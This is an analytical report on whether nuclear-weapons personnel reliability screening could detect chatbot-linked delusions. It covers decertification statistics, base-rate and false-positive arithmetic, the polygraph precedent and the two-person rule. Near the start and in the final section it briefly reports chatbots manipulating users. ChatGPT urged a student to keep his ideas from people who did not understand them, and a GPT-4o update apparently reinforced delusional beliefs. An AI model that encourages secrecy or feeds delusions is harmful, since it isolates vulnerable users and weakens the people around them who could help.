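Operators could hide chatbot use more easily than the airmen or the missile officers could hide what they did. Both groups depended on other people, any of whom could slip up or leave evidence on a phone. Someone who talks to a chatbot at home needs no accomplice, and a urine test can't detect the habit. Healthy users now have little reason to hide it, but a rule that put their jobs at risk would give them one. A deluded user may have a different reason. ChatGPT urged the Danish student, for example, not to share his ideas with people who did not understand them.

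Peers would again stay silent when a delusion did show at work. People now talk about AI routinely, so a colleague could take a strange claim about a chatbot for enthusiasm or a joke. Colleagues who use the same chatbot may also find its answers less odd, or may not want to draw attention to their own use. But Jelly's and Drizpaul's colleagues at least had something to report, whereas most of the early signs in the chatbot cases were visible only at home.

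Ignoring records would be less of a problem at first, because someone whose delusion is a few weeks old usually has no record of it. Their file would look clean, as Metcalf's did. The chat log would be the fullest evidence, but it is not among the records officials can review. A hospital visit would create a record that could be ignored, but the notes might not mention the chatbot, and a monitor would have to pass them on.

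### Why nobody knows how many people the program misses

These cases show that the PRP and similar programs miss some people, but not how often. Working that out would require the program's sensitivity, the share of unsafe people it removes. Sensitivity cannot be calculated here because nobody knows how many of the people the program removed were really unsafe, or how many unsafe people it missed.

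Unstable people the program missed usually become known only when something happens. Most unstable people never kill anyone, so someone who is unwell for a few months and then recovers or leaves the service never appears in the record. Removals are just as hard to interpret, because nothing happens whether the removed technician would have harmed somebody or been fine.

Suppose a program removes 90 unsafe people, and four others are discovered because they commit violence. Its sensitivity appears to be 90 out of 94, or 96 percent. If another 86 unsafe people finished their service without incident, the program's records would be the same, but its true sensitivity would be 90 out of 180, or 50 percent.

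People have drawn opposite conclusions from the number of people removed under the PRP. Sauter reported that Navy officials defended the program in 1990 by pointing out that fewer than 2 percent of the 25,340 people cleared in 1988 had turned out to be unstable. That seems to be based on the 436 who lost their clearances that year, many of them for drugs or misconduct. The program caught those people after they had passed the initial screening, so the figure doesn't measure how many it never caught. Abrams took the 1,900 removals in 1990 as a sign that at least that many unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The number of unstable people still serving could have been much higher or lower.

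The National Research Council faced the same problem in biological laboratories. The government had rejected only 192 of 31,349 applications for access to dangerous pathogens, or 0.6 percent. The low rate could mean that the screening was too lax, or that employers had already screened out high-risk people. The committee could not tell which, because it did not know how many high-risk people had applied.

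An independent check can sometimes reveal what a program missed. At Malmstrom, investigators found evidence on the phones without relying on anyone to come forward. They substantiated 79 cases, and apparently not one officer had reported the cheating in the two years before. The sensitivity of self-reporting and peer reporting for that offense at that base was therefore about zero, no matter how many other cheats the investigators missed. It would probably be higher for mental illness, since people may sympathize with a sick colleague and can report them without confessing to anything.

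An equivalent check for delusions would have outside clinicians examine a random sample of certified members and compare their findings with what the program already knew. The sample would have to be large. In an old study that Abrams cites, 3.8 percent of nuclear submarine crew members needed a psychiatric consultation, and 8 percent of those referred were psychotic. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would include about three cases, and some of those people might hide their symptoms from the clinicians too.

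## People the program removed or turned away, and the cost

A reliability program can also mistakenly remove someone who would have done the job safely. Commanders have removed tens of thousands of people under the PRP, and nobody knows how many of them were safe. The effects on people who stay in the program are easier to see. Some avoid doctors, which could be one reason they use chatbots.

### Decertifications from 1975 to 1990

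Abrams compiled the Pentagon's yearly counts for 1975 to 1990. The table gives six of the sixteen years.

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The program shrank by 44 percent, probably because the military had fewer weapons, stored them at fewer sites and relied more on automated security. The decertification rate also fell. Abrams found no evidence that monitoring had become laxer, and attributed the drop mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. In surveys, the share of service members who had used drugs in the past month fell from 27 percent in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985. Even at the lower decertification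 rate of about 3 percent a year, roughly one member in nine would lose certification during a four-year posting.

| Reason for decertification | People, 1975–1990 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30.0% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20.3% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16.1% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15.3% |
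| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10.5% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 7.8% |

These figures add up to 66,133, which matches the total of the yearly counts. Abrams gives the total as 66,503, which seems to be a misprint. The count for attitude covers only 1978 to 1989, so officials presumably recorded such cases under other reasons in the remaining years.

A chatbot-linked delusion would probably have come under "traits." Abrams puts psychiatric and behavioral problems at about 24 percent of decertifications in 1975 and 27 percent in 1990. Because the overall decertification rate fell, the share of all members removed for such problems fell from about 1 percent in 1975 to 0.8 percent in 1990, when it amounted to some 500 people.

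Later figures are sparse. In 1992 GAO reported that permanent removals had been below 4 percent a year for several years. The Department of Energy had a similar program, and *Personnel Security Assurance Program* covers the people who left it between 1992 and 2000. Generally, fewer than 5 percent of each year's removals resulted from conduct that raised doubts about someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most of the others were administrative, for example because an employee had retired or paperwork was late. A raw count of removals is therefore a very poor measure of how many people were unsafe.

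### How many of the people removed were safe?

Abrams writes that at least 1,900 unstable people were in post at any one time, but that is the number removed over the whole of 1990. The average number in post on any day would have been about 160 if each person had been unstable for one month before removal, or 3,800 if each had been unstable for two years.

His conclusion also assumes that all 1,900 were unstable. Someone who smoked marijuana at a party and someone with schizophrenia would each have counted as one decertification. Officials had recently gained the power to remove people for aberrant behavior without a doctor's confirmation. The same figures could therefore instead mean that broad rules removed many people who would never have caused harm.

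Nobody can observe how a removed person would have behaved on duty, so the statistics can't show which reading is closer to the truth. The facts behind a removal can be right even if the prediction is wrong. A positive drug test shows that someone took a drug, but that person might never have mishandled a weapon.

The closest thing to a follow-up is the Air Force's early 2016 review of 3,167 guards it had earlier decertified or turned away. According to GAO's 2017 report, 2,628 of them (83 percent) regained eligibility. GAO explains that some grounds for disqualification are temporary, such as a medical problem that heals. The Pentagon had also dropped some grounds, including poor job performance after hypnosis. Decertified people can generally ask for reinstatement once the original reason no longer exists, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)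 Explained* (2025).

The 83 percent figure suggests many disqualifications did not reflect a lasting defect. It doesn't show that 83 percent were mistakes, because someone can be unfit one year and well the next. The review also tested whether people met the standards, not how they later behaved, and it presumably excluded those the Air Force had already forced out. A better test would compare the later records of the 2,628 with those of guards who never lost their eligibility.

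### What reviewers found in 2014

After the exam cheating at Malmstrom and other incidents, the Secretary of Defense ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. One of them, the *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2014), drew on visits to bases and conversations with people of all ranks. It accepted the purpose of the PRP but called the way the services ran it "enormously wasteful, harmful," and said it failed to help commanders judge who was fit for duty.

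At some units with special conditions and many PRP posts, 40 to 50 percent of the people assigned could not be certified. Each rejection could leave the post unfilled for another 60 to 90 days, and the next person then needed a long time to qualify. At a 50 percent rejection rate, a unit would on average turn away one person for each one it accepted, which would add two or three months to the time needed to fill a typical post. These figures describe the worst-affected units, and the reviewers gave no average for the whole program.

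Certified members also lost working time over trivial matters. Commanders suspended people for a broken finger or a sprained ankle, or for an eye appointment because the doctor might dilate their pupils. Many units suspended anyone who had a medical or dental appointment off base, although no Pentagon or service rule required it. One clinician who supported four sites ordered a complete review of every newcomer's records, even for people who had been in the program before. The review could keep newcomers from working for six to eight weeks.

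Commanders and clinicians put up with this largely because they feared inspectors, who could look through years of records for a single lapse. The reviewers thought the focus on medical records also drew attention away from more serious risks. In 2010, commanders and program monitors had told a Pentagon advisory panel that they were far more worried about the risk from stress over work, family or money than about the risk from medicines.

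The rules led some especially conscientious members to go without exams and treatment they needed, because a suspension would have left their team short. Others said they were "stressed" to get out of unpleasant duties, which members called "playing the card." Self-reports could therefore lead officials to underestimate or overestimate members' problems. The reviewers did not count how many people did either.

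One of their recommendations was that officials suspend people only for an actual cause, not for "the potential for cause." Long hours with a chatbot, without any other sign of trouble, would be at most a potential cause.

### How the Pentagon lightened the load

The Pentagon accepted much of this criticism. It simplified the standards and, as GAO described in 2017, changed the inspections. Inspectors had been reading hundreds of files. They could fault a commander for certifying someone who had since done the job without any problem, and they cited people for using the wrong color of ink on a form. Under the new rules, they came every 24 months instead of every 18 and relied mainly on interviews and discussions of hypothetical cases. The Air Force also set up a central office to check the paperwork of people moving into PRP posts.

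The Air Force took its guards out of the PRP in 2016 because too few qualified under both the PRP and Arming and Use of Force. It first tried the rewritten Arming and Use of Force standards at six bases. Guards who could not meet them had to retrain for another job or leave.

Officials at one nuclear wing told GAO that people had become more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes. That is encouraging but limited evidence. When GAO wrote its report, the Air Force had not yet reviewed how well the new standards for guards worked. In 2021 GAO found that a survey of morale and working conditions, a key measure of progress on the guard force, had missing data, data-entry errors and low response rates. The Pentagon could not tell whether its changes had solved the underlying problems. It is also unclear whether the lighter rules let more unsafe people through.

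The suspensions for medical appointments show that officials can apply a modest rule more broadly than it requires. If the Pentagon told officials to consider chatbot use, one who was worried about the next inspection might suspend everyone who admitted to long sessions.

### Major Hering's question

Major Harold Hering is the best-known person to lose his place in the program, though he was not accused of being ill, drunk or careless. In 1973 Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, was training to launch nuclear missiles. The course explained to his satisfaction how two officers check each other before a launch, but not what checks applied to the president, who would give the order.

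Hering told Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that he asked his instructor about this after class, and that the instructor told him to put the question in writing. He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered to, but with "a conflict of conscience," because he would have to place blind faith in one man's judgment. Richard Nixon was president at the time, and the Watergate scandal was under way.

The Air Force pulled Hering out of the course about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being." He eventually asked for other duties. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion, stopped him from flying, permanently disqualified him from the reliability program and took away his Top Secret clearance. After two years of appeals he had to leave the service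 and became a truck driver.

General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, gave a different account. He wrote that Hering had repeatedly said he would turn the key, but each time added a condition, such as having to believe the order was legal. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. The historian Alex Wellerstein was still trying to get access to the Air Force's side of the case when the episode aired.

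The argument for removing Hering rests on deterrence. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if the other side doubts that the United States would respond. An enemy might well doubt that if launch crews could decide for themselves whether an order was justified. Hering argued that his oath required him to obey only lawful orders, and that he had no way to tell whether an order was lawful.

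The disagreement is partly about what "reliable" means. A launch officer must always launch on a valid order and never without one. Nobody seems to have suspected Hering of being willing to launch on his own. If screening is meant to find unsound judgment, his removal was a false positive, but if it is meant to guarantee obedience, his removal may have been correct. The present criteria require both sound judgment and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty, so they do not settle the question. The statistics also do not show how many of the 10,132 people removed for poor attitude had doubts like Hering's and how many were just bored or wanted to leave.

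Ron Rosenbaum, writing in Slate, believes the rules of the time were meant to weed out trainees who asked questions. He is not neutral, since he dedicated a book to Hering, and one disputed case from the 1970s is not enough to show that officials routinely removed doubters. But the case does point to a risk in judging operators by what they discuss with a chatbot. A missile officer who wonders whether an order could be unlawful might ask ChatGPT, and a nervous official could see the chat log as a sign of disloyalty or the start of a delusion. Removing such people would also weaken the two-person rule, which depends on each person being willing to object.

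### Why operators avoid doctors

Fear of losing their jobs also affects what people tell their doctors. The clearest figures come from airline pilots, who, like PRP members, can lose their duties if a doctor finds them unfit.

*Mental health of airline pilots in France* reports an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots. Twenty-eight percent did not want to disclose psychological symptoms to the doctor who certifies them, because they feared losing their medical certificate. Fifty-four percent said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so would not affect their careers. Pilots who chose to answer the survey may be unusually concerned about the subject, and people don't always do what they say they would.

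*Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review of earlier research, gives rates of major depression among pilots between 1.9 and 12.6 percent, roughly the same as in the general population, but finds that pilots disclose mental health problems disproportionately rarely. They also tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues', so some would fail to report a problem even if they had nothing to fear.

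*Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety* summarizes research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that military aviators often admit to avoiding health care for fear of being grounded. PRP members have a similar reason to avoid doctors, and the 2014 review suggests that some do.

Concealing a health problem can be deadly. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that in 2015, pilots' unreported health problems played a part in 5 percent of fatal accidents in American general aviation, which excludes airline and military flights. The estimate covers all kinds of health problems, and the true share is probably higher because investigators cannot always prove a connection.

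The PRP encourages members to step aside temporarily when they are under strain. Removal is officially not a punishment, but a member who expects to lose desirable work may see it as one.

### Chatbots in place of doctors

An operator who is afraid to see a doctor might confide in a chatbot instead. It is available in the middle of the night and creates no medical record for a PRP clinician to read. Many people already use chatbots this way, including more than a third of the British adults in the October 2025 survey. It is unclear how many operators do, or whether those who avoid doctors do so more than others.

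If many members avoid doctors to protect their jobs and turn to chatbots instead, the screening itself causes some of the heavy chatbot use. The most troubled members would spend the most time with chatbots, so an official who compared heavy users with everyone else would find more symptoms among the heavy users, even if chatbots had harmed none of them. Heavy use would still be a sign of distress, but making it safer to see a doctor might be the better remedy.

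Asking members about chatbots could also make the problem worse. Some might hide their use, and others might stop. Stopping would probably help someone whose delusion a chatbot was encouraging, but someone who was just anxious or lonely might lose the only outlet that had seemed safe.

An anonymous survey could help show whether operators are using chatbots in place of doctors. It would ask whether they had avoided care for fear of losing their duties, how severe their symptoms were and how often they used a chatbot for emotional support. If those who avoided care used chatbots more than others with equally severe symptoms, substitution would be a likely explanation. A stronger test would be to offer confidential care at some bases before others and see whether the use of chatbots for emotional support falls first at those bases.

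## How many people a chatbot-use question would flag, and how many cases it would find

Even if every member answered honestly, a question about heavy chatbot use would probably flag thousands of healthy people for each person who went on to develop a delusion, because such delusions are rare, heavy use is common, and the link between them is fairly weak. Nobody has measured all the numbers needed for an exact estimate, but a rough one is enough to compare the question with other ways of finding the same people.

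### A worked example

Suppose a program asks 10,000 certified people once a year whether they are heavy chatbot users, and flags everyone who says yes.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 10,000 | Assumed, but close to the size of the PRP in 2016 |
| New chatbot-linked delusions | 1 per 10,000 people a year | Assumed |
| Heavy users | 10% | Measured among US adults, assumed for operators |
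| Risk to heavy users compared with everyone else | 2.5 times | Assumed, based on a survey of something similar |
| Honest answers | 100% | Assumed |

The base rate is the least certain of these. The 28 Vanderbilt cases reported by Psychiatric News amount to about 0.4 per 10,000 patients a year. A rate of one per 10,000 allows for cases that doctors missed, but it may still be too high for operators, who should be healthier than psychiatric patients.

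The share of heavy users comes from the large survey of American adults that linked daily AI use to depression. According to Malay Mail (2026), 10.3 percent of respondents used generative AI daily in spring 2025, including 5.3 percent who used it several times a day.

The figure of 2.5 comes from the odds ratio Buck and Maheux found for early symptoms, rather than delusions, in people who use chatbots several times a day. An odds ratio nearly equals a risk ratio when a condition is rare, so 2.5 would be about right for delusions if frequent use is linked to them as strongly as it is to those symptoms, which nobody has tested.

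To find how many cases the question would catch, give each of the 9,000 ordinary users and non-users one share of the risk, and each of the 1,000 heavy users 2.5 shares. The heavy users then hold 2,500 of 11,500 shares, or 21.7 percent. With one case expected a year, about 0.22 of a case would be among the people flagged. The sensitivity is therefore about 22 percent, and the false positive rate is about 10 percent, because nearly all heavy users stay well. The formula for positive predictive value gives:

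(0.217 × 0.0001) ÷ [(0.217 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.9999)] = 0.0217 percent

That is one person in 4,600. A program of this size would flag 1,000 people a year and find one case about every four and a half years, on average. Picking 1,000 people at random each year would find one every ten years, on average.

Even this estimate is too favorable, because it counts anyone who becomes ill in the year after answering, and most of them would still be well when asked. If a delusion lasts three months on average, only a quarter of a year's cases exist at any one time, and the program would flag about 18,000 people for each one who was deluded when asked.

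Dishonest answers would further reduce the number of cases found. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (Nevin, 2009) found that, among service members who deployed to Afghanistan in 2007, answers on a mandatory health questionnaire did not reliably show whether someone had a recent mental health diagnosis. If half of the heavy users who became deluded had denied heavy use, the question would identify about 11 percent of cases.

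### Which input matters most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | People flagged | Cases among them | Sensitivity | People flagged per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.22 | 22% | 4,600 |
| Base rate ten times higher | 1,000 | 2.2 | 22% | 460 |
| Heavy users at 10 times the risk | 1,000 | 0.53 | 53% | 1,900 |
| Half the workforce are heavy users | 5,000 | 0.71 | 71% | 7,000 |

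The number of people flagged per case depends most on the base rate, and a base rate ten times higher would cut that number to a tenth. A stronger link between heavy use and delusions helps less, and its benefit has a limit. Even if every case occurred in a heavy user, the program would still flag 1,000 people per case.

But a base rate of ten per 10,000 is hard to believe. *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members* (2026) gives the Army's yearly rates of new diagnoses from 2021 to 2025, the highest of any service, as 25.9 per 100,000 soldiers for schizophrenia and 68.3 for other psychoses. Together these are at most 9.4 per 10,000, since one soldier can appear in both groups. For the base rate to be ten, chatbots would have to be involved in practically all of the Army's recorded psychosis, or in many cases that never reach a doctor.

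Widespread heavy use is much more plausible. The Pentagon offers its staff commercial chatbots through a platform called GenAI.mil. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official's estimate that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. That is 17 percent of personnel, not counting private use at home. The next day, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official. Many of these people presumably use the platform briefly for office work, but a question that counted daily use as heavy would flag them too. The 71 percent sensitivity in the last row is high only because the question flags half the workforce.

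For one flagged person in 20 to be a true case, the base rate would have to be about 230 per 10,000, more than 20 times the Army's recorded rate of psychosis. If every case occurred in a heavy user, 50 per 10,000 would be enough. The question could also be worth asking at a much lower rate if following up a "yes" placed almost no burden on anyone, for example if it led to a confidential five-minute conversation rather than a suspension. Having that conversation with each person flagged would take just under 400 hours per case found.

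### The polygraph precedent

The same arithmetic applied when the government gave polygraph (lie detector) tests to employees of its nuclear laboratories to find spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test that would rate a spy as more suspicious than a loyal employee nine times out of ten. The committee thought real polygraph screening was less accurate.

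| Setting of the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Set to accuse few loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The committee called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for screening employees. The chatbot question would do considerably worse. If there were ten cases among 10,000 people, it would find about two and flag 1,000 people. At its second setting, the polygraph would also find two but flag only 41.

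False alarms had already caused trouble at the CIA. A commission on FBI security, quoted by the National Research Council, found that several hundred CIA officers at one point had unresolved polygraph results. Some were in effect suspended for years, with "a devastating effect on morale."

The Department of Energy later cut its planned testing from more than 20,000 people to 4,500, according to an Albuquerque Journal editorial reproduced by NMSR (2003), a New Mexico science group. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms, but the committee pointed out that it does not change the chance that a given loyal employee will fail. Asking only people in critical positions the chatbot question would have the same limitation.

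The chatbot question has one advantage over the polygraph. A psychiatrist can examine people who may be deluded, though a few patients manage to hide it, whereas no more accurate test existed for employees who failed a polygraph. But the committee thought polygraphs might still deter some spies or prompt confessions. A question about chatbot use can't deter anyone from having a delusion, though it might persuade people to use chatbots less.

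### A sign in someone's behavior

A rarer and more specific warning sign would do much better than heavy use. Suppose colleagues watch for remarks such as a claim that a chatbot has given someone a secret mission. Assume that they notice and report such remarks in half of true cases, and that they also report 0.1 percent of healthy members each year. Among 10,000 people, colleagues would report about ten healthy members for every 0.5 true cases they report. The positive predictive value is just under 5 percent, or one true case for every 21 people reported.

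Both assumptions may be optimistic. Many signs appear only at home, and Jelly's fellow Marines at Bangor kept quiet about the signs they saw. Vaguer signs, such as tiredness or irritability, would also produce far more false alarms. But even with much worse figures, colleague reports would require fewer investigations per case than the chatbot question. If colleagues reported only a tenth of true cases and 1 percent of healthy members, officials would look into about 1,000 people per case, compared with 4,600 for the chatbot question.

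### Asking about chatbots second

A question about chatbot use becomes more useful once there is another reason for concern because, as the National Research Council explains, an earlier screen removes many healthy people and so raises the base rate among those who take the next test. Among people whom colleagues have reported, the odds of a true case are 0.5 to 10, or 1 to 20. If 21.7 percent of the true cases and 10 percent of the others are heavy users, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 21.7 ÷ 10, or about 2.2, by Bayes' rule. This raises the chance of a true case from just under 5 percent to about 10 percent. A "no" lowers it only to about 4 percent, so it should not end the inquiry.

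Hours of use would add even less if the reported sign itself involved a chatbot, since most of the people reported would then be heavy users, ill or not. More specific questions should help more. An official or clinician could ask whether use had suddenly increased, whether the person was losing sleep over it, and what the conversations were about. Suppose half of the true cases gave a worrying answer, but only 5 percent of the false alarms did. A worrying answer would then multiply the odds of a true case by ten, and one in three people who gave one would be a true case. These shares are invented, but clinicians could measure the real ones by asking the same questions of patients with new delusions and of healthy heavy users.

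### When one missed case could be a catastrophe

The National Research Council accepts that more false alarms are worth tolerating when a missed person could do more damage. Someone might go further and argue that false alarms don't matter at all when the job involves nuclear weapons. A few thousand awkward interviews may seem worthwhile if the one case in 4,600 is a missile officer.

How many depends on the chance that a missed case would lead to disaster. On staff time alone, the question is worthwhile if the harm exceeds this amount:

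harm needed = staff time per case found ÷ chance that the case would otherwise have caused a disaster

Suppose each flag takes two working days to resolve, for an interview and a review of records. Finding one case then takes 9,200 days, or about 40 years of one person's work. Suppose an undetected case has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, given the two-person rule and the other safeguards. For the screening to be worth the work, the disaster would have to do harm equal to 4 million years of work. If each person killed loses 40 years of life, and a year of life counts the same as a year of work, the disaster would have to kill 100,000 people. If the chance were one in a million, it would have to kill a million people.

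A nuclear explosion in a city could kill that many people, so the objection can succeed if the follow-up is brief. It is much weaker if officials respond with three-month suspensions, because the staff time then comes to 1,150 years per case, and at a chance of 1 in 100,000 the disaster would have to kill nearly 3 million people. That many vacancies could also make the work less safe. The Council's committee advised against basing polygraph policy on such calculations, because too many of the inputs are guesses and some of the consequences can't be measured on a common scale. The calculations can still show what assumptions the objection requires.

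High stakes are also a reason to use whichever method finds the most cases for the effort. Spending two days on each of 1,000 heavy users would take 2,000 days a year. The same time would allow about 190 days for each of the ten or so people whose behavior had worried a colleague, far more than needed. Some of that time could go toward training people to notice and report the signs.

Lost candor is a more serious problem for the objection, because people who hide their symptoms may also cause a disaster. Suppose self-reports, colleagues and doctors now reveal half of all chatbot-linked delusions. Adding the question would raise that to 61 percent if nobody became more secretive. But if fear of the question reduced what the other sources revealed from 50 percent to less than about 36 percent, the program would miss more cases than before. If half of the deluded heavy users also lied when asked,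 that threshold would be about 44 percent. Neither threshold depends on how bad the disaster would be, because a worse disaster increases the harm from every missed case equally.

Nobody has measured how a question about chatbot use would affect candor, but a drop of that size is conceivable among people who fear for their jobs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ramstein Airmen Work Together to Change ‘Lie to Fly’ Culture* cites a 2023 review in which 111 of 264 military pilots had misrepresented or withheld health information.

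The question could also deter people with more common problems from seeking care. In 2025, about 1,100 of every 10,000 active-duty service members received a new mental health diagnosis, most often of an adjustment disorder, anxiety or depression. If the question led one in 100 of them to avoid care, 11 people a year would go without help, compared with 0.22 cases found. Most of the 11 would pose no danger to a weapon, but some might be suicidal or drinking heavily. The question would do little to find them. Daily AI users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression in the survey that Malay Mail reported, so flagging a tenth of the workforce for heavy use would catch only about 13 percent of people with depression.

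A "no" could also do harm if officials took it as reassurance. The risk among the 9,000 people not flagged would be about 1 in 11,500, barely lower than the 1 in 10,000 for the whole workforce. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among security officials that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. It calculated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed three such tests before doing considerable damage. A supervisor who knew an officer had denied heavy chatbot use might be slower to act when the officer began to say strange things.

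## Whether two people still check each other when both use the same chatbot

The two-person rule is supposed to limit the damage when screening misses an unfit operator. It works best if the partners' failures are unrelated. If each partner independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unfit on a given day, both will be unfit on about one day in a million. Studies of real pairs suggest that a second person usually adds less protection than this, even without a chatbot.

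### Two nurses and one dose

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. In an independent check, each nurse separately confirms the patient, the drug and the dose. In a "primed" check, one nurse gives the other information that may influence the result, for example by reading out the dose and asking whether it looks right.

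In a recent simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines while researchers planted errors for them to find. Nurses checking alone caught 66 percent of the errors, and pairs making independent checks caught 78 percent. If the partners' misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have missed only about 11 percent (34 percent of 34 percent) and caught about 89 percent. The second nurse prevented about a third of the misses instead of two-thirds. Only nurses with at least five years' experience clearly benefited, catching 63 percent alone and 83 percent in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73 percent alone and 67 percent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

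Independent checks are rare on real wards. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports on direct observation of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1 percent) were independent, and the required checks had no significant effect on errors. Nurses also chose to double-check 416 other doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for these. That may be because a check works better when people think it matters, or because careful nurses make fewer errors anyway.

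Findings from other studies differ on how much double-checking helps. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that double-checking works better than single-checking. Only three of the 13 were of good quality, and one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks.

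*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse make proper checks less likely. Each nurse may also leave the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Familiarity can also lead nurses to skip checks. One nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* explained why they skipped the full check of an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today."

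Nuclear crews probably do better than busy nurses, since breaking the two-person rule is a serious offense and inspectors look for violations. But their checks can also be primed rather than independent. If two technicians each ask the same chatbot about a strange reading before they discuss it, the same source has primed both of them, although each may sincerely believe they reached their own conclusion.

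### The second person in the cockpit

In March 2015 a Germanwings airliner crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Prosecutors believe one of the pilots, Andreas Lubitz, locked himself alone in the cockpit and steered the plane into a mountain. He had been treated for mental health problems in the months before, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, at first saw no reason to change its procedures hastily. A day later it announced that two crew members would have to be in the cockpit at all times, according to Scientific American's *Lufthansa to Toughen Up Cockpit Rules*.

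The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued similar advice three days after the crash, but in July 2016 it began letting airlines decide for themselves. German airlines dropped the rule the following year. Their trade association told DW that the rule did not make flying more secure and created other risks. A crew member had to enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left for the toilet, so the door opened more often and gave an attacker more chances to get in.

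In support, the association cited 1,074 hijackings since 1931 and only four other pilot suicides of this kind, according to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017). Hijackings from decades ago are a poor guide to the risk now, because airlines fitted much stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The four suicides are a better argument against the rule. The pilot was alone in the cockpit in only two of them, so in the other two a second person was apparently there and did not prevent the crash.

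In May 2026, EASA revised its advice again and went back to preferring two people in the cockpit at all times (EASA, 2026). The stated aim is to keep control of the aircraft if a pilot who is alone becomes incapacitated, which is a different problem from a pilot who means to crash. An earlier three-year study for the agency also found that one pilot could not yet match the safety of two, partly because nobody cross-checks a lone pilot's actions, according to afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

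Deliberate crashes are too rare to tell from these policy changes whether the rule prevents them. The second person was also often a flight attendant, who could open the door or raise the alarm but could not be expected to notice a subtle flying error. The nuclear rule is stricter because it requires each partner to understand the task.

### How a backup can make people careless

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can make nuclear weapons less secure. One cause can defeat all the guards at once, and each guard may do less because the others are there. An organization that feels well protected may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

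In August 2007, Air Force personnel in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews were supposed to check the missiles along the way, but nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half.

Sagan's argument rests on theory and case histories, so it does not show how large the effect is. In the simulation with nurses, the less experienced nurses found 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, presumably because they relied on the second. Operators might rely on a chatbot in the same way. If both partners assume it would have pointed out a problem, both may look less carefully.

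A shared chatbot could weaken two partners' checks on each other in three ways. Both could develop the same delusion, both could get the same wrong answer, or a partner with sound judgment could ask the chatbot about a worry and drop it because of the reply. The evidence for these three differs a great deal.

### Could both partners develop the same delusion?

People can share a delusion without any technology, as in *folie à deux*. Silveira and Seeman's *Shared Psychotic Disorder* (1995) reviewed 61 published cases. Most involved married couples, siblings, or a parent and child, and about two-thirds of the pairs were socially isolated. Two missile officers are alone together during a long shift, but they go home to other people afterwards, and units can change who works with whom.

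Two partners who use the same chatbot could arrive at the same belief without ever discussing it, because each had been having similar conversations with the same model. An update like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025 could also affect both of them in the same week.

Some of the people described in accounts sent to the Human Line Project came to hold the same beliefs. If two of the people with delusions happened to work together, there would be about a 21 percent chance that both thought the AI was conscious. Similar chatbot replies could explain this, but so could films and news stories about conscious machines.

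Sharing a general belief is very different from agreeing to do something dangerous. In many chatbot-linked delusions, the user believes they have a unique role, such as the discoverer of a new theory or the only person who can free the AI. Two operators who each believed this about themselves might well distrust each other. No published case appears to involve two coworkers who separately developed the same chatbot-linked delusion.

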